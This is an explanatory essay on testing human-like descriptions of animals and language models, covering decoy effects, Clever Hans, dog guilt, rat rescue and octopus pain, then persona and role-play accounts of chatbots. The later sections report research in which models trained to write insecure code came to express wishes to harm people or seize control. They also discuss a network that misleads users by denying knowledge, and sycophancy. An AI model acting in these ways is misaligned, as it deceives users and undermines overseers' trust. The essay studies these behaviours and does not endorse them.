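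A perfectly rational agent should also have stable preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee half the time, offering her a third drink she likes less shouldn't make her choose tea more often. Economists call this principle regularity. People and other organisms sometimes violate it. Hemingway (2021) lists slime moulds, frogs and fish among the species whose choices between options have changed when an inferior one, or decoy, was added, but notes that we still know little about the conditions that produce these effects.

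The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no brain. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested how it chooses between foods. In one experiment, described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, slime moulds could choose a food with 3% oatmeal in the dark or one with 5% oatmeal under a bright light, which damages them. They chose each about equally often. The researchers then added a food with 1% oatmeal, also in the dark. Few slime moulds went to it, but about 80% now chose the 3% food and about 20% chose the 5% food.

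In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), Melissa Bateson and her colleagues offered 16 wild hummingbirds artificial flowers. One type held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution, and another held 45 microlitres of 30% solution. A third type, the decoy, held 10 microlitres of 35% solution, which was both less and weaker than what the 15-microlitre flower held. In people, a decoy like this usually makes the option that is better on both measures more popular. With the decoy present, the birds' preferences shifted towards the 45-microlitre flower instead. Treating the birds as perfectly rational would have led to a wrong prediction, and so would expecting them to respond to the decoy as people usually do.

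An earlier hummingbird study, *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds* (1999), found a complete reversal of preference. It used three types of flower that all held 30 microlitres on average. The amount was constant in one type, varied a little in another and varied a lot in the third. When the birds had only the constant and slightly variable flowers, they preferred the constant ones. When they had all three types, they preferred the slightly variable ones. Bateson and colleagues mention only four birds that faced both choices, but all four chose the slightly variable flowers more often when there were three types.

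These animals may not have been irrational. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that researchers can tell people what the options are, whereas animals have to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. A decoy can therefore affect how hungry an animal is when it chooses. The 45-microlitre flowers gave the hummingbirds energy at the highest rate, about 92 joules per second, compared with 82 for the 15-microlitre flowers and 60 for the decoy. If birds that spent some visits on the decoy took in less energy, they had more reason to choose the richest flower, which would explain why their preferences shifted towards it.

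Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an experiment with grey jays that varied the birds' past experience instead of adding a decoy. One group first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while another made 25 choices between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside another, which probably seemed more dangerous to reach. The second group was more willing to go for the three raisins. But these jays had collected only about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the first group, so they had more to gain from the extra food.

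Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on starlings. The birds chose between a larger reward after a longer wait and a smaller reward after a shorter one. One of the two decoys left the birds with less food overall. Six starlings tended to prefer the larger reward more strongly when they had trained with that decoy. The researchers gave another six extra food to make up the difference, and the effect disappeared. They also produced the effect without a decoy by changing how much the birds ate. With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself, and the researchers don't claim that hunger explains every such result.

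Hunger is a less natural explanation when the animal can't eat the decoy. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report that unavailable food influenced the choices of free-ranging animals. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* reports that unavailable food also changed how mice foraged, and suggests that they were responding to an apparent missed opportunity. This response might be useful in the wild, where food an animal can't reach now may still indicate what it could find later.

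An inferior option can also be useful as part of a longer plan. Suppose a bird has ten minutes to feed. It can eat a nut, which takes all ten minutes and provides 10 units of energy, or a beetle, which takes four minutes and provides 6. It should choose the nut. Now suppose there is also a seed pod, which takes six minutes and provides 5 units. The pod is worse than the other two, both in total and per minute. But the bird can now eat the beetle and then the pod, for 11 units, so it should leave the nut. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows more generally that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can violate the usual rules of consistency, because its present options may soon disappear or better ones may return.

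These explanations can make it too easy to defend the idea that animals choose well. If we can always invent a reason why an odd choice was sensible, we are treating the animal like Dennett's lectern, whose desires we chose to fit what it did. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this by changing the starlings' food intake and checking whether the birds' choices changed as predicted.

### When the limits matter

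The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that slime moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as how much energy they provide. We can predict such a choice by treating the slime mould as perfectly rational and ignoring how it works. This fails when the slime mould has to trade food against light and a decoy is present. Latty and Beekman suggest that organisms compare options with each other because this takes less processing than working out the value of each one separately. If so, the choice is explained by limited processing capacity, which the model of a perfectly rational agent leaves out.

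We can often find out whether a limit matters by adding it to the model and seeing whether the answer changes. When we apply Hamilton's rule to siblings, we assume that animals always recognise them. Suppose instead that they sometimes help an unrelated animal by mistake, and that helping again leaves the helper with 2 fewer offspring and the recipient with 5 more. If they make this mistake one time in ten, the average relatedness falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Then r × B is 2.25, which is still more than 2, so the gene for helping still spreads, and a biologist who wants to know whether helping will evolve can ignore the mistakes. If they make it one time in four, r × B is only about 1.9, so the gene dies out and the biologist has to include the mistakes in the model.

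Sometimes researchers want to explain where organisms fall short of perfect rationality. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants, unlike slime moulds, are unaffected by decoys in some situations. A perfectly rational agent with fixed preferences would ignore the decoy in both cases, so that model can't explain the difference. To explain it, researchers have to study how each reaches a decision, including how strongly early support for an option attracts more support.

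## How human descriptions of animals are tested

Someone who says a dog feels guilty can test that claim. She first has to say what she means by guilt and what it should make the dog do. Then she needs a rival explanation and a situation where the two predict different behavior, like the blocked route that distinguished the cheese-seeker from the gradient-follower. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, recommend using our empathy with animals to make predictions and then testing them. They think comparisons with humans fail when we know too little about an animal's biology, evolutionary history and ecology.

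### The horse that seemed to calculate

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as he would teach a child, and Hans appeared to add, work with fractions and read. A commission looked for trickery and found none. Hans also answered strangers' questions when von Osten was away, so he couldn't have depended on secret signals from his owner.

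The psychologist Oskar Pfungst considered whether Hans was instead responding to something questioners did without knowing it. If the questioner knew the answer, Hans would tap the right number of times under either explanation, so his earlier correct answers could not show whether he was calculating. To find out, Pfungst needed to use questions whose answers the questioner did not know.

Pfungst had questioners hold up number cards, sometimes without looking at them. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card, and 8% when the questioner had not. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum, and Hans usually got it wrong.

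Pfungst then fitted Hans with blinkers. Hans was right in 50 of 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 in which he couldn't, so the signal had to be visible. Questioners tended to lean forward slightly to watch the hoof, and to raise their heads a little when the count reached the number they expected. Pfungst made these movements on purpose, without asking anything, and got Hans to tap whatever number he wanted. This was the most convincing step, because even a horse that could calculate might have failed the earlier tests if the blinkers and unfamiliar procedures upset it.

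The idea that Hans could calculate had failed, but it had helped Pfungst decide what to vary. A horse that can add doesn't need a questioner who knows the sum, so Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew it. The explanation that replaced this idea also partly describes Hans in human terms, since it says that he watched people closely and read their movements better than they could themselves. Pfungst learned to read these movements too. He played the part of the horse in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number, and nearly all of them gave the answer away with the same small movement.

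Keeping the questioner ignorant is now a common precaution, and it works whatever the questioner believes about horses. The philosopher Mike Dacey thinks psychologists need precautions this specific. In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* (2017), he describes "intuitive anthropomorphism" as an unconscious shortcut for understanding animals. He argues that we should treat it like any other cognitive bias, using experiments to find out when it misleads us and choosing controls to match. Merely resolving to be cautious may have no effect on an unconscious habit.

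### Morgan's canon and simplicity

The best-known general precaution is Morgan's canon, which Dacey rejects. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan told psychologists not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. He later added that they could use the higher explanation if they had independent evidence that the animal had the higher faculty. For example, if other tests had already shown that a horse could count, a psychologist could use counting to explain a new trick.

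Morgan thought that explaining an animal's behavior in human terms was often simpler, and warned that this didn't make the explanation true. He pointed out that a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado River's canyon than a river wearing away rock over long ages, but scientists don't accept that explanation. People often misread his canon as a rule to prefer the simplest explanation.

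Morgan based his canon on evolution. If higher faculties evolved from lower ones, some animals will have the lower ones without the higher, so we need evidence before we credit a species with both. Morgan also doubted that animals are just lesser versions of people. He thought it more likely that a dog surpasses us in some faculties and falls short by different amounts in others. The alternatives were that a dog lacks only our highest faculties, or that it has all our faculties reduced in the same proportion. He admitted that the view he favored was the hardest of the three to work with.

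Morgan's argument gives us a reason not to assume that a dog has a certain higher faculty, but no reason to assume that the dog lacks it. The philosopher Elliott Sober has long argued that simplicity alone can't justify that second assumption either. His *Parsimony and models of animal minds* uses model selection theory, the study of how to choose between statistical models, to give the canon a narrower justification. On this view, a model that attributes only lower-level states to an animal is preferable to one that adds higher-level states, such as beliefs about what others believe, if both fit the data equally well.

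Each adjustable quantity in a model lets it fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns, which can make its predictions worse. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing models, adding a quantity is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the quantity describes something higher or lower, so it can favour a single belief over a long list of special rules, like the list we might need for the mover in the maze.

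Psychologists have used simplicity both to criticise and to defend the hypothesis that chimpanzees can read minds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor*. Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans was the "lower" one, if reading a stranger's posture really is a lower ability than adding. But he couldn't have worked out from Morgan's canon that the signal was a head movement.

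### The guilty look

Many owners say their dogs look guilty after doing something forbidden. The dog may look away, flatten its ears, lower its tail or slink off. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this description with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. The owner came back and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly.

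| What happened | If the look shows guilt | If the look is a response to scolding |
|---|---|---|
| Dog ate the treat, owner scolds | Guilty look | Guilty look |
| Dog ate the treat, owner greets | Guilty look | No guilty look |
| Dog did not eat it, owner scolds | No guilty look | Guilty look |
| Dog did not eat it, owner greets | No guilty look | No guilty look |

Owners usually scold dogs that have misbehaved and greet dogs that haven't. The two explanations predict the same behavior in those cases, so years of living with a dog may not help an owner decide between them. Horowitz misinformed some owners about what their dogs had done, so that some dogs were scolded when they had behaved and others were greeted when they had misbehaved.

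The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't, but they looked guiltier when their owners scolded them. Scolding had the most effect on dogs that had obeyed. With only 14 dogs, the experiment could have missed a small effect of eating the treat. But if the look showed guilt, we would not expect the innocent dogs to react most strongly to scolding.

Scolding can't explain a guilty look that appears before a dog's owner has discovered anything. Owners may report such looks, but when Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi tested owners in 2012, they couldn't tell from a dog's greeting alone whether it had eaten food in their absence. A dog may also have learned that its owner is usually angry when there is a chewed shoe on the floor, which would require no sense of having done wrong.

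These experiments are good evidence that the look is a poor sign of guilt, but much weaker evidence that dogs never feel guilty, since a dog could feel guilt and show it in another way or not at all.

People's displays of guilt aren't very reliable either. In 1996 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, and 69% of them signed a confession. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in 2013 against comparing animals with an exaggerated idea of what people can do, a mistake he called "anthropofabulation". One example is concluding that dogs can't feel guilt because innocent dogs look guilty when their owners scold them, without running a similar test on innocent people.

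### Rats that open doors

In the rat experiments, the human description has held up in more of the tests. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, locked a rat in a narrow tube and let its cagemate loose in the arena around it. Only the free rat could open the door. Nobody taught it how, but it had repeated sessions over 12 days to learn. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door and did so regularly, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, so an interest in tubes can't by itself explain the difference.

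The researchers also gave some rats a choice between two tubes, one holding a trapped cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. These rats opened both tubes about equally quickly, in no fixed order, and left an average of one and a half chips for the cagemate.

Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues suggested that the free rat shares the trapped rat's distress and acts to end it. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues proposed in 2014 that the free rat may just want company. Both explanations predict that a rat will open the door if doing so lets its cagemate join it, so researchers have looked for situations where the predictions differ.

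One way to test whether a rat frees a trapped cagemate only for company is to let the trapped rat out into a separate area. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) cites an earlier finding that rats kept opening the door even then. It also reports that rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, opened a tube to get chocolate but did not free a cagemate, so the drug had not made them too drowsy to open the tube. In another experiment, rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool, but left the door shut when the pool was dry. If they had only wanted company, they should have opened it both times.

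| Test | Shared distress predicts | Wish for company predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freed rat comes out elsewhere | Opens | Does not open | Opened |
| The free rat has taken an anxiety-reducing drug | Does not open | Opens | Did not open |
| The companion is in a dry pool | Does not open | Opens | Did not open |
| The tube is empty after many trials with a rat in it | Does not open | Does not open | Opened |

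Neither explanation predicts the last result in the table, which comes from *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020). The rats' performance also improved over the trials, resembling a learning curve, so part of what looks like helping may be habit. Habit could affect the first result too, because a rat that has learned to open a door for company might keep opening it for a while after this no longer brings company.

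Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, controlled for habit. They first trained rats to open the door of a tube, then measured how quickly the rats opened it when the tube was empty. The rats opened the door faster and more often when the tube held a cagemate, so the cagemate's presence affected their behavior even after they had learned to open the door.

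Rats are also selective about whom they free. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014) compared how white rats treated cagemates, strangers of their own strain and rats of a black-hooded strain. The white rats freed white strangers, but they freed black-hooded strangers only if they had lived with a black-hooded rat. This could reflect sympathy for their own group, but a rat that only wants company may also prefer the familiar kind.

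A more basic objection is that the trapped animal may not be distressed. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, gave hamsters access to a tube like the ones in these experiments. The hamsters tended to stay in or near it, and they kept entering it even after sessions in which they had been locked inside for 15 minutes. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes apparent rescues by mice to their interest in the restraint device. If being in the tube is pleasant, the free animal can't be responding to its companion's misery. But hamsters live alone in burrows and may like tubes more than rats do, and the objection doesn't apply to the rats in the pool.

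The wish for company explains too little of what the rats do. Distress is probably part of the explanation, but it could be the free rat's own distress. A person may comfort a crying baby on a train because she pities the baby, or because she wants the noise to stop. The drug experiment can't separate these motives, since midazolam should weaken both. Giving the free rat a quiet place to go could separate them, because a rat that only wanted to stop feeling bad could then leave its cagemate in the tube.

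Recent writers describe the rats more carefully. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) distinguishes prosocial behaviour, which benefits another animal, from empathy, which involves feeling and understanding another's suffering. There is strong evidence that rats free each other, but much weaker evidence that they understand each other's suffering. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) suggests comparing animals on several dimensions of empathy instead of asking only whether they have it. It discusses a scenario, adapted from the 2011 experiment, in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for the chocolate. The rats in the experiment opened the tubes holding the cagemate and the chocolate in no fixed order, so the scenario makes them seem somewhat more selfless than they were.

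### Mechanical descriptions

Some explanations that compete with anthropomorphic ones describe animals in terms borrowed from machines, which is known as mechanomorphism. Karlsson (2012) points out in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* that these terms are also analogies, though they can sound neutral. His main example is the biologist John Kennedy's comparison between animals and heat-seeking missiles. A missile moves in accordance with its designers' purpose but has no purpose of its own. Kennedy used this to explain how natural selection could give an animal's behaviour a function without giving the animal an aim.

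Karlsson thinks this is a good way to explain the distinction, but objects that Kennedy seems to also treat the comparison as a reason to deny that animals have conscious purposes. A missile's lack of purposes is no evidence that a hungry dog has none. In the terms we used for vampire bats and debt, Kennedy moved the lack of conscious purposes from the neutral analogy to the positive one without testing it.

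Eileen Crist, whom Karlsson also discusses, objects to technical language because it makes individual animals disappear and presents them as objects. Karlsson doesn't think this justifies giving up mechanical terms, since they can describe something true about an animal, but he thinks nobody should take them to be the whole truth. He would like researchers to judge human and mechanical terms by the same critical standards.

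Experimenters can test mechanical descriptions in the same way as human ones. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. If the rewards have only built a fixed reaction to the lever, the rat should press as much as before after it stops liking the food. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats pressed less after the food had become associated with illness, which fits the human description better. The illness had nothing to do with the lever, and the rats received no food during the test. But Adams found the next year that rats with much longer training went on pressing about as much as before, which fits the mechanical description better.

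### Relatives and strangers

Frans de Waal calls the error of refusing to see human traits in our close relatives "anthropodenial". If a chimpanzee and a person both put an arm around the loser of a fight, de Waal thinks the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause them to do it. Otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways within a few million years.

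An explanation with fewer evolutionary changes isn't always much more probable, though. That depends on how often the trait changes and how long the two species have been evolving separately. We can see this in a simple model in which a trait appears or disappears at random, with the same average waiting time for each. Without any information about relatives, a species has a 50% chance of having the trait. If people have it, the chance that another species has it too is:

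probability = ½ × (1 + e^(−2T/X))

Here X is the average waiting time for a change, and T is the total time along both lines of descent since the common ancestor. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line perhaps 6.5 million years ago, from the rat line about 90 million years ago, and from the octopus line roughly 600 million years ago. T is twice the separation time in each case.

| Species | Trait changes once in 200 million years | Trait changes once in 2 billion years |
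|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 94% | 99% |
| Rat | 58% | 92% |
| Octopus | 50% | 65% |

The model's waiting times are invented, and real traits change less regularly. But it shows why human experience is a reasonable first guide to chimpanzees and can be almost no guide to octopuses. It also shows why an animal's relatedness to us justifies some human terms more than others. If fear depends on brain circuits that rarely change and guilt evolved recently, a rat's relatedness to us is decent evidence that it feels fear but poor evidence that it feels guilt.

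De Waal offers an evolutionary explanation for the rats' behavior in the door experiments. In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, he suggests that old neural circuits let mammals "make the situation of others their own to some degree". He thinks these circuits may have begun with mothers' care for their young, which might explain why every female in the 2011 experiment opened the door and only about three-quarters of the males did. However, there were only six females, and even if females were no more likely than males to open the door, there was about a 13% chance that all six would.

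Morgan had already considered how to judge the minds of animals only distantly related to us. He imagined a thinking chronometer that wants to understand other timepieces. When it opens a similar but simpler watch, it can reasonably infer a similar but simpler mind. When it opens a kitchen clock, it finds weights and a pendulum where it has a spring and a balance wheel, so it declines to give an opinion. Morgan thought people were in the same position with insects and molluscs. To the objection that all animals live in the same world and need minds suited to it, he answered that living in the same world hasn't given insects bodies like ours.

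Gordon Burghardt, who studies reptile behaviour, uses human imagination even with animals very different from us. In his "critical anthropomorphism", a researcher imagines herself in the animal's situation, using what biologists know about its senses, nervous system and way of life, and derives a hypothesis to test. Williams, Brosnan and Clay give an example in *Anthropomorphism in Comparative Affective Science* of what can happen without that knowledge. Bats have eyes, and we can't hear their calls, so someone imagining herself as a bat would probably assume that bats find their way by sight. The psychologist Clive Wynne thinks that even the critical version is unscientific. Burghardt answers that it is a way of finding hypotheses, which experiments then have to support.

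Burghardt applied the method to hognose snakes, which roll over and lie limp when a predator threatens them. A person playing dead would check whether the danger had gone. If the snakes do something similar, they should take longer to recover while something is watching them, whereas a reflex of fixed length would last the same time either way. In 1988 Burghardt and Harry Greene reported that young snakes took longer to recover when a person stared at them than when the person looked away. This prediction can succeed even if the snakes don't know what death is.

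For octopuses, the evidence has to come almost entirely from such tests and from nerve activity. An octopus that pulls its arm away from something harmful could be in pain, or it could be reacting by reflex and feel nothing. In experiments published in 2021, Robyn Crook therefore tested whether an injury affected octopuses' later choices. Octopuses that were put in their preferred chamber after an injection of dilute acid into an arm later avoided that chamber. Injured octopuses also came to prefer the chamber they were put in after receiving a local anaesthetic, while uninjured ones did not. A withdrawal reflex does not explain these choices, but pain would, and so would an unfelt state with the same functional role.

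## Describing language models in human terms

When a language model writes that it is in pain, the sentence is much weaker evidence of pain than the same sentence from a person. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, in which people often mention what they want, fear and regret. A model that has learned to continue this writing will mention these things too, whether or not it has anything like wants or fears.

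Descartes thought that using words appropriately in every kind of situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. For centuries no machine could do this, so his view was hard to test. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text without enough evidence, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud.

But the training may also give a model human-like patterns of behaviour, and then human terms could help predict what it does. For example, learning how fear affects people's decisions helps a model continue a story about a frightened man. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and that its decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. If they did, the term "panic" helped predict the model's decisions as well as its words.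 A difficult point in the game could have caused both the panicky text and the bad decisions, though, so this is only weak evidence that one led to the other.

### Network, conversation and character

Suppose a user says that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, knows her sister's name. She could be talking about the network, the conversation or the character. The network is the large set of numbers that training produced. It usually stays the same while people use it, so it hasn't learned the name. The conversation contains the name because she typed it an hour ago. The character is the helpful assistant whose words the network generates.

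*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that we talk to something virtual that can last through a whole conversation. Different computers may produce successive replies, but each receives the earlier text. Similarly, several machines may store and update an online shopping cart, yet it is a real thing that a customer can fill and come back to.

We can often tell which of the three a description fits by changing one and keeping the others the same. If the sister's name is gone in a new conversation, the knowledge belonged to the old conversation. If a model stops being polite when we tell it to play a pirate, the politeness belonged to the character.

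The distinction between a system and the characters it writes matters most when we ask whether a model is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system as a whole misleads the user, although neither character is lying.

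### The guessing game

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested describing a chatbot as playing a role. People could then keep using words such as "believes" for the role without implying that the network has beliefs. The network calculates how likely each next word is, given all the text so far. A program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text begins by introducing a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, the likely continuations are what such an assistant would write.

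Shanahan and colleagues thought a chatbot was more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part than an actor who knows hers before she goes on stage. They used the game of twenty questions to explain why. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This wouldn't happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start.

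Suppose four objects still fit, and the chatbot would name them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Two attempts would name the same object 36% of the time. If the chatbot had already chosen an object and reported it honestly, they would match every time. Two different answers are therefore strong evidence that it hadn't chosen, but matching answers are only about 2.8 times as likely if it had chosen as if it hadn't.

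Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in text the user doesn't see. Many later systems write hidden text before they reply, so conclusions from the game don't apply to every use of a language model.

Generating a reply several times can also help identify why a model said something false. If the model is making something up, its answers should vary a lot. If it is playing an honest character but has learned wrong information, they should stay much the same. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might keep naming France as the champions. A model playing a deceptive character may also give steady answers, but they should depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age or mileage, whichever the buyer didn't know. An investigator could play a buyer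 who knows only the age, then one who knows only the mileage, and compare the answers.

So the role-play account allows human terms, and it provides tests for some of them. Role-played behaviour can still cause harm. If a chatbot with access to email plays a swindler and persuades someone to send money, that person loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing networks that had learned only to predict text, and they said it was unclear how well their account would fit after further training.

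### A character that training selects

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic extend the account to that further training. In their persona selection model, the network first learns to write as many kinds of character. Developers then reward it for good replies to users, which mainly selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. The researchers think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel.

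This account helps to explain a surprising result. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when users had asked only for ordinary help. The models also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. According to Marks and colleagues, the training works like evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network initially treats the Assistant as helpful with probability 98%, careless with probability 1% and malicious with probability 1%. A helpful character would insert a flaw one time in 1,000, a careless one 20% of the time and a malicious one half the time. By Bayes' rule, a single flaw raises the probability of malice to about 63% and lowers the probability of helpfulness to about 12%. Now suppose the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security. All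 three characters would probably write it, so the flaw would barely change the initial probabilities. When researchers changed the requests in this way, models trained on essentially the same code did not become broadly malicious.

Real training is messier than this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to say that training only updates such probabilities. But describing the model in human terms did lead to a prediction here. Someone who thought only about code would have had little reason to expect the change in the request to matter, whereas anyone who has taught children knows that praising a child for playing a bully on stage is different from praising her for bullying.

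Other behaviour fits the account less neatly. Some models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to write a sensible character here and failing, like a novelist who gives a chemist the wrong boiling point because he doesn't know the right one. That may be true, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour is put down to bad character-writing, very little could count against it. The best support for the account comes from predictions that could have turned out wrong, like the one about flawed code.

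*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives another prediction from the account. If later training only selects a character that the network could already write, questioning the original network should tell us a lot about how the finished assistant behaves.

Critics doubt that the account will hold as training changes. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts it as roughly true of current assistants but calls it incomplete. A model that solves problems at length may write an answer, write "wait", write another answer and finally pick the best. That routine doesn't require a character, though a character could still affect which answers the model considers and which it picks. A kind robot making coffee wouldn't consider kicking a baby out of its way. The essay's main concern is systems far more capable than people, because the training text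 contains no real example of such a character and training would have to extend the Assistant in ways that human experience can't predict. A commenter replied that traits developers have reinforced all along would mostly persist as the system became more capable.

Marks and colleagues agree that much more training by reward could produce goals that belong to no character. They say their account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their post, *The persona selection model*, thought the question especially important if this training comes to use more computing than prediction does.

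Even if the account is right, the character need not resemble an ordinary person. The account is therefore compatible with *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), whose title seems to claim the opposite. A tireless, polite assistant who knows a lot of chemistry is a recognisable character but a poor stand-in for most people in a psychology experiment. The study also found that giving models details about individual participants, such as their age, had only a minor effect on how well the models predicted each person's responses. So when a model is told to answer as a particular 60-year-old, we can't conclude that it thinks like her.

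### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also investigate whether human terms fit a network by changing its internal activity and watching what it writes, much as Wong and colleagues used light to change the flies' decisions. Marks and colleagues describe several such experiments. Templeton and colleagues found patterns of activity that were strong when a model processed text in which people were sarcastic, secretive or excessively flattering. When the researchers added one of these patterns while the model was writing as the Assistant, the Assistant began to show the corresponding behavior.

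Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. They found that one pattern had become more active, and that it was also active when the network processed quotations from morally dubious characters. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* loosely compares such patterns to parts of the brain.

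These experiments are better evidence than the model's account of itself because the researchers changed a cause and saw the effect. The results suggest that the network has a state with part of the functional role of a trait such as sarcasm. The state responds to sarcasm in other people's writing and produces it in the Assistant's. But researchers may find it easiest to identify patterns that match familiar human ideas, and Marks and colleagues warn that this could make networks look more human inside than they are.

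*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that programs could detect emotional content in a network's activity equally well before and after the training that produces an assistant. This fits the view that the network learned about emotion from human writing. The paper presents the result as support for using psychological terms as tools, not just as convenient metaphors.

That is reasonable if the terms name states that help to control behaviour. But a network needs to represent grief to predict what a widow will write, and it may do so without grieving, just as a reader can recognise grief on a page without feeling it. As with the map inside the maze-solving model, a more direct test would be to change the state and see what the Assistant does. If researchers strengthened a pattern linked to fear and the Assistant then avoided risky actions, we would have good reason to say that it has something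 that plays part of the role of fear. That wouldn't settle whether it feels anything, as with the octopuses.

### One set of wants or many

People who describe a model as an agent often imagine that it has a single set of goals and pursues them everywhere. This is an idealisation, and it may be further from the truth for language models than for animals.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used the same 500 tasks to fit a separate set of preferences to the model Gemma 3 for its usual character and for each of 15 others that researchers told it to play. The researchers then selected six characters for further study, partly because their preferences differed measurably from those of the usual character. The question "What does Gemma want to do?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which character Gemma is playing.

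A model's statements about itself can also be a poor guide to how it behaves in other sessions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared what models reported about their intentions with how they behaved. On a task testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the correlation between report and behaviour was 0.47 when both came from the same session, but −0.07, close to zero, when they came from separate sessions. Giving the models a character to play raised the separate-session correlation only to 0.09.

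A likely explanation is that, within a single session, a model can read what it has just said about itself and act consistently with it. If so, asking a chatbot whether it will flatter us may influence what it does next without revealing a lasting trait. People also try to live up to what they have just said, but we expect an honest person's description of herself to remain informative on another day.

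Other evidence suggests that some preferences extend beyond the assistant character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message rather than reply to it. The user was about to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks to set. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, which the model strongly prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the same tendency appeared across many pairs of tasks. Before its training as an assistant, the network usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

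Marks and colleagues list three possible explanations. The network itself may want to avoid the harmful task, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, including the user, or the network may have come to expect stories in which things happen as the Assistant wants. The result doesn't fit a perfectly rational agent well, since wanting a coin to land on heads is no reason to predict that it will.

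### Believing

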